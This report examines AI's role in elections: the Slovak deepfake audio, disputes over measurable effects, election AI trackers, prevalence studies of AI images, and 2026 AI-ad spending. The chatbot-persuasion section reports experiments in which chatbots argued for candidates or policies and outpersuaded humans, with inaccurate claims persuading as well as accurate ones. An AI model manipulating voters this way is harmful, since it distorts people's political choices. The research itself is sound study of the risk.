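In Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024), Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, said he had seen malicious uses of AI in most major elections but "a lack of evidence that it measurably affected any election results". The faked audio from Slovakia, one of the 2023 cases on WIRED's list, shows why such evidence is so hard to obtain.

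Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that the recording spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, posted it to more than 10,000 followers on Telegram. Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied it was genuine, but Slovak law restricts media discussion of an election just before the vote, which made their denial harder to spread.

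Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators blamed the recording, and The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated that a digital fake had "swung" the election. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the audio played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters for Fico, though its summary calls the analysis speculative because data were lacking.

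Much of the suspicion arose because Šimečka had seemed to be ahead in the polls, including the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point out that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to answer pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. The exit polls are also weak evidence because they ask people how they have just voted, and anyone the recording persuaded would already have changed their vote. A gap between an exit poll and the result therefore points to a fault in the poll.

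Many other factors also favored Fico. De Nadal and Jančárik describe years of pro-Russian propaganda, the government's collapse the previous December, and growing weariness with the war in Ukraine. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. Such voters were more likely to believe the recording, but also more likely to vote for Fico without hearing it. To isolate the recording's effect, a researcher would need to know who heard it before voting and how similar people who had not heard it voted. Nobody has that information, partly because the clip circulated on Telegram and by email.

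De Nadal and Jančárik do not rule out that the recording had an effect. They object to studies that infer misinformation is harmless because people consume little of it on average, since those studies cover few countries and a small group can have a large political influence. They also stress that prominent politicians shared the clip. The evidence is consistent with either no effect or a modest one, and it gives no good reason to believe that the clip decided the election.

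### Small effects or too little data

*Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (July 2025), draws a firmer conclusion, that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. It relies less on trackers than on decades of research into persuasion. A review of 40 American field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. If professional campaigns with large budgets struggle to change votes, a fake video from an unknown account should be even less likely to change them.

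They concede that researchers need much better data, but argue that if AI content had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect should still have shown up in discrepancies between the polls and the results or in odd patterns of turnout. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) had already objected to such verdicts in March, in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*. They cited the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, "political misinformation is not an AI problem", as an example of a premature conclusion. They had tried to build an archive of AI use in American politics and found it nearly impossible. Few political consultants submitted examples, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns. Google and Meta label some political advertisements as digitally created, but the data researchers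 can download omit the label, so the team had to look through the advertisements by hand. Brennen and colleagues argue that a short list of known cases cannot support a conclusion in either direction, because so much AI use is hidden from researchers.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Brennen and colleagues accept that the worst predictions failed and that nobody has found widespread use of AI to deceive American voters in the general election. Simon and Altay accept that subtle effects may have escaped notice. They still disagree about how much the lack of a detected effect can prove, which depends on the size of the effect. A ten-point shift across a country would be hard to miss, but a one-point shift would not stand out, because an ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points in each direction. A single constituency, such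 as the one Beauty Begum narrowly lost in Bangladesh, may have no reliable poll at all.

Simon and Altay are therefore right about large national effects, and they have good general reasons to expect small effects. Brennen and colleagues are right that WIRED's list is not enough to settle whether AI affected the elections. Kapoor and Narayanan showed that the known deceptions could have been carried out without AI, but not that AI had no part in the problem.

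### Persuasion by chatbot

Most of this argument concerns fakes that many people could see. A chatbot can also argue with voters one at a time, and researchers have tested this in experiments since the 2024 elections.

Early results on AI persuasion were mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor letting the reader converse with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Simon and Altay cite similar findings about tailored messages from GPT-4. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British adults, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, depending on the model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

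People's attitudes to a policy are easier to change than their votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential race with a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the gain remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai say ordinary political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

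Newer models do better in direct comparisons. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In one, a short video of a human advocate raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Advertisements that shift opinion as much as the video did in a paid survey have close to no effect on votes in a real campaign, partly because the survey makes people watch and asks for their opinion immediately afterwards, so the chatbots' lead over the video is better evidence than the absolute size of either effect.

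*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did and 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a debater. It seems to have come from the volume of information, because the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

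This evidence weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's cost argument. A voice actor can replace a cloned recording, but a skilled human hired to hold a text conversation does not appear to be as persuasive as a chatbot. Their point about distribution still holds, since someone has to get voters to talk to the chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. It still concludes that the present threat is small, because campaigns cannot easily get large numbers of voters to talk to chatbots, but predicts that the risk will grow as more people use them.

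Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without any campaign having to find them. WIRED's chatbot entries record factual errors that a journalist or researcher could reproduce. A conversation that gradually changes someone's mind produces no clip and may contain no error, so the project would almost never record it.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect on a November election, but one in the last week of the campaign, or a habit of asking the same chatbot about politics, could have more.

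## How other trackers and measured samples compare

Researchers can test what WIRED's list suggests about AI in elections by comparing it with lists that other groups compiled under different rules, or with prevalence studies. A prevalence study measures how much of a defined body of material, such as the election images posted on a platform in one week, is AI-generated.

### Five other trackers

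Rest of World launched its tracker on 16 April 2024, six weeks before WIRED's. It covers countries outside North America and Western Europe and relies on contributors there who know the local language and politics. In GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections*, Victoria Turk said that a reporter with that knowledge may notice that a scene is unlikely and can then check whether the people pictured were there. Her team also used detection software but considered none of it foolproof. At launch, most entries came from Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which had already voted. Those three countries account for only 10 of WIRED's 78 entries.

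The German Marshall Fund (GMF) includes cases from 1 September 2023 onward in its Spitting Images tracker, a start date it chose so that the faked Slovak recording would be included. The tracker covers pictures, sound and video but not text, so a chatbot's wrong answers would not qualify. GMF requires credible coverage of each case and looks for a second source when the first is a small local outlet. It also notes when experts dispute that AI was used, which would have suited the Tim Walz video better than WIRED's rule of either listing a case or leaving it out.

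New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) opened the AI Political Archive with two partners, one of them the foundation of the American political consultants' association. According to CSMaP's *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024), the archive was meant to record harmless as well as malicious uses of AI, especially in state and local races that the national press rarely covers. Brennen and colleagues, who worked on the archive, found county campaigns that disclosed using AI in their Meta advertisements and a voter pamphlet that a language model had reportedly helped draft.

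Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database covers any politically relevant fake, including ordinary users' posts, whether or not an election is near. It also includes cheapfakes, as well as genuine material that somebody called fake. Including the genuine material lets it record the liar's dividend, which WIRED's rules excluded.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, used global media reports to study all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) found incidents in 40 of them (80%), compared with the 22 countries on WIRED's list.

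| Tracker | Start | Scope | Source of cases | Test for inclusion | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Launched 30 May 2024, some cases from 2023 | Any generative AI use around the 2024 elections | Own reporting, readers | In actual use, with high certainty that AI was involved | 78 |
| Rest of World | Launched 16 April 2024, cases from January | Any use around elections outside the West | Local reporters, readers | Reporters verify the use of AI | Under 100 |
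| GMF | Cases from 1 September 2023 | Election-related images, audio and video worldwide | News alerts, other databases, public | Credible coverage, with a second source for small outlets | Under 200 |
| NYU archive | Launched 8 July 2024 | American campaigns, especially state and local | Own research, consultants, public | Researchers validate each case | 71 |
| Purdue | Cases from 2017 | Political deepfakes and cheapfakes | Researchers' collection, including users' posts | Concerns a politician or a political event | Just under 500, or over 700 |
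| IPIE | Published May 2025 | 50 countries with national elections in 2024 | Global media | Reported political use, vetted by a panel | 215 |

Adding these totals would count many cases more than once. The Biden robocall is in both WIRED's list and the NYU archive, and WIRED and Rest of World both recorded the Belarusian AI candidate. The trackers also borrowed from one another. GMF, for example, drew on the AI Incident Database. Trackers that list the same case may all be relying on the same news report.

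The trackers can't usefully be ranked by size because they count different things. GMF counts several deepfakes with the same message as one instance, while a database of individual posts could list each one separately. The Abundance Institute's tracker lists more than 46,500 news articles about AI and the American election, and hundreds of them may be about the same fake.

The size of a single tracker can be uncertain. In March 2025, Brennen and colleagues put Purdue's database at just under 500 examples, while the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) put it at over 700 records. CDT may have counted the database's cheapfakes and genuine material. Brennen and colleagues also imply that GMF's tracker had fewer than 100 cases, while CDT says only that it had fewer than 200.

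### Difficulties the trackers shared

Isabel Linzer's case study for CDT examines eight trackers, including all those in the table except IPIE's. She interviewed the researchers behind seven of them, but not WIRED's, so her account of WIRED's project relies on what WIRED published.

The most serious difficulty was getting data from technology companies. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit, had tracked foreign interference in the 2020 American election and scored each case partly by its engagement on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. It had to drop that measure in 2024 because Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring social media, and other platforms had restricted access to their data. Trackers could therefore establish that a fake existed more easily than they could find out how many people had seen it. Zeve Sanderson of the NYU team called building such databases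 "an extremely bad use of anybody's time", since the companies already hold the information.

All the projects had difficulty identifying AI content. The Purdue team accepted some uncertainty in distinguishing AI images from conventional edits and expected the problem to grow as fakes improved. GMF relied mostly on the judgement of journalists, academics and fact-checkers, so their mistakes could end up on its map.

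Requests for public submissions produced little, and some projects received none. Publishing the fakes also risked spreading them. Purdue's researchers were reluctant to share their collection widely before they had watermarked it, and GMF does not link to sexual deepfakes or to pages that do.

Small teams had to do most of this work by hand. The Abundance Institute collected articles automatically, but the results included irrelevant material, and the institute abandoned software meant to judge each article's tone. DFRLab had more success using Anthropic's Claude to classify cases and then reconciling the results with independent human coding, although the team had to rework its instructions after an update to Claude during the project.

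A tracker built from news reports will also make AI use look more harmful than it is. The NYU team told Linzer that most of the harmful uses it found had already been in the news, while its own searches mainly turned up innocuous ones. This bias may change over time. Kevin Paeth of the AI Incident Database pointed out that some harms will stop being newsworthy as they become common, even if they remain as dangerous. The number of reported cases could then fall simply because editors had lost interest.

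### Harmful, deceptive or merely unrealistic

IPIE (2025) classed 69% of its incidents as having a harmful role in the election, while Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in half of WIRED's entries. These findings may not conflict, because Kapoor and Narayanan judged each maker's intent, whereas IPIE describes its incidents as "portrayed" as harmful, which suggests that it recorded how media reports presented them.

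An item can be harmful without being deceptive, as when a chatbot's wrong answer about voting rules causes someone to lose their vote. Of the 78 entries in WIRED's list, 39 are deceptive and another ten are not deceptive but involve AI errors, hateful images or sexualised fakes. Together they make up 63% of the list, which is close to IPIE's 69%, so the different definitions could explain most of the gap even if the two lists had similar contents. This is only a rough check, because a journalist might not describe every deceptive entry as harmful.

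IPIE would also have had difficulty judging intent, since 46% of its incidents had no known source. Reporters can describe the damage a fake might do without knowing who made it, but such descriptions don't measure harm. Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, acknowledged that the effect of AI on a particular election remains hard to measure. She also said that harmful misuse had "largely eclipsed" the potential benefits in 2024, but a count of media portrayals can't establish that.

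Purdue researchers used a third test, whether a fake looked real. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 fakes from the 2024 American presidential race by realism and by whether they flattered their subject. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative, the kind most people imagine when they hear "deepfake". Another 10.1% were realistic and positive. The remaining 78.3% were unrealistic, such as pictures of Donald Trump with P'Nut, a pet squirrel whose killing by the authorities had become a political cause. The percentages fit a total of 69 rather than 70, which would mean that eight fakes were realistic and negative.

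This evidence from a different collection supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that much political AI content was not meant to fool anyone. Rest of World's team also told CDT that it rarely came across material intended to deceive. But neither collection was a random sample, and eight items are too few for a precise estimate of how common realistic attacks were.

Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined "two prominent tracking projects" to get a broader picture. The abstract doesn't name the projects, so it is unclear from the abstract whether WIRED's was one. They distinguish seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. They use these to discuss whether the communicator is authentic and whether the content is correct, which a single verdict on deception combines. The Venezuelan avatars,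 for instance, were artificial but accurate, while the "Swifties for Trump" posts came from a real candidate but made a false claim.

### Images in the Canadian election

These lists can't show what share of election material was AI-generated, because they leave out material that wasn't. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues measured that share for images. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the federal election. They found the posts through election keywords and selected Reddit forums, and on X they left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

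Livernoche and colleagues' software flagged 5.9% of the images, or about 11,000. The share was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. They call all of these deepfakes, a word they use for any AI-generated image, including art and cartoons. About half were benign or had nothing to do with politics, and many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,220 images from the same collection that they had checked by hand. It was right about 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. If *p* is the true share of AI images, the share that the detector flags should be:

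0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*)

The first part is the fakes it catches and the second is the real images it flags by mistake. Setting the total to 5.9% gives a true share of about 6.6%, which supports the researchers' view that their overall figure is slightly too low. But for Bluesky, the same calculation gives 1.8%, below the reported 2.2%. Real images are so numerous there that mistakes at a rate of 0.8% would make up more than a third of the flagged images. That rate is based on only eight or nine mistakes in the test, so these corrections are approximate.

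The share of flagged images was 9.2% for accounts that the researchers' language model classed as right-leaning and 3.9% for those it classed as left-leaning. Part of the gap reflects the platforms people used, because Bluesky had many left-leaning accounts and few AI images. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%.

Flagged images made up 7.9% of the sampled posts on X but drew only 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Most of the accounts that posted many flagged images had small followings. Realistic fabricated images that resembled news were uncommon but got more views than most other political categories, so an occasional fake could still reach many people even though the average was low.

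The results cover only still images on three platforms, not video, cloned voices, Facebook, TikTok or private messages. Earlier work doesn't establish a clear trend either. *Synthetic politics*, a 2024 American study by Zhiyi Chen and colleagues, estimated that roughly 12% of images in X posts about the presidential election were AI-generated, but it used a different detector and selection of posts.

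### What American candidates published

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Sarah Tran and Nic Weber of the University of Washington studied candidates instead of the public. They identified 12,977 candidates who ran for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025, and collected whatever they could find of the candidates' websites, X posts and campaign emails. Detection software flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images.

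They also gave each campaign a score from 0 to 1 for how much of its content appeared to be AI-generated. Average scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House, and between 2023 and 2024 in mayoral races. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers. The rise is plausible, but some of it may reflect a different mix of races. Regular House elections take place only in even years, so the 2025 House candidates were all running in special elections.

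The image figure is less certain than the text figure. The researchers used a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and tested it on 340 images from the earlier American study, half of them labelled as AI. It disagreed with the labels on 21.7% of the images. AI images that it missed made up 16.5% of the sample, and ordinary images that it flagged as AI made up 5.2%. The researchers concluded that the model is conservative in labelling images as AI.

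That holds for a collection in which half the images are AI-generated. The 5.2% error rate amounts to about 18 of the 340 images, all from the 170 labelled as ordinary, so the model wrongly flagged about one ordinary image in ten. At that rate, it would flag a larger share of a collection with no AI images than the 6.1% it flagged among the campaign photographs. It must therefore have wrongly flagged ordinary campaign photographs at a lower rate, but nobody measured that rate. The true share of AI images could be well below 6.1%, or above it if the model missed many of them.

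The same problem affects the finding on disclosure. The researchers found no AI disclosure in 505 X posts with flagged images, but if many of those images were ordinary photographs, there was nothing to disclose. The evidence from text is stronger, because independent tests have found that the text detector, Pangram, rarely mistakes human writing for AI. It flagged 7.5% of the website samples, yet the researchers found only one AI disclosure across the campaign sites. Most of this nondisclosure is probably legal, since state laws generally cover only materially deceptive material. Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI overall, although federal candidates used slightly less.

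Campaign spending reports show some AI use that detectors cannot find. The researchers matched 129 candidates to official reports of spending on AI tools, and the detectors had found no AI content from 48% of them. Many had paid for software that helps with fundraising calls or transcribes meetings, which produces no content that voters or detectors would see.

### The 2026 midterms

For the American midterm elections of November 2026, the best figures cover paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertisements, began counting those made or enhanced with AI. In May, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 advertisements and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers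 Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported the group's October count of 220 advertisements. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a final spending figure more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle.

The growth is real, but a single overlooked television campaign from 2024 could change the multiple greatly, because it implies a total for that year of about $62,000 at most. The share of all political advertising is a steadier measure. In May, AI advertisements accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put political advertising at almost $3 billion by 9 August, which would make the September figure a little under 3%. The dates do not match exactly, and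 the group regards its own count as too low.

Republican candidates and their supporters sponsored 80% of the advertisements in the September count, and Deck put their share at 90% after the election. Of the September advertisements, 69% carried no disclaimer about AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to a patchwork of state laws. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because the group found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers.

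Wesleyan's researchers, like WIRED's, followed news reports and looked for visible signs of AI, so they may have missed uses that were neither reported nor obvious. But they also attached a cost to each case, which WIRED did not, and could compare the sum with a known total.

### What each method catches

The Biden robocall would not have appeared in any of these samples, because it was a phone call. A sample of social media posts might have included the videos from Bangladesh that falsely announced a candidate's withdrawal, but only as one or two items among many thousands, and the software could not have detected that the candidate was still running. People had to find that out. Trackers record such findings, including who made a fake, whom it targeted, and how close to the vote it appeared. These details are more useful than a percentage for rare events that could do serious damage in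 one constituency.

A tracker would have missed nearly all of the 11,000 images flagged in Canada. Most were memes or illustrations with small audiences, and no newsroom had reason to cover them. A reader of WIRED's list therefore can't tell how much ordinary AI content surrounds the notable cases, or how few people look at it. Because Livernoche and colleagues applied one test to every post, they could also compare platforms and parties.

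Better data from the platforms would help with both methods. Brennen and colleagues propose that Google and Meta add a column to their downloadable records of political advertisements showing whether each one used AI. Researchers could then directly calculate the share that did and pick out individual advertisements to investigate. But the column would depend on advertisers telling the truth, and it would not cover unpaid posts, private messages or conversations with chatbots.
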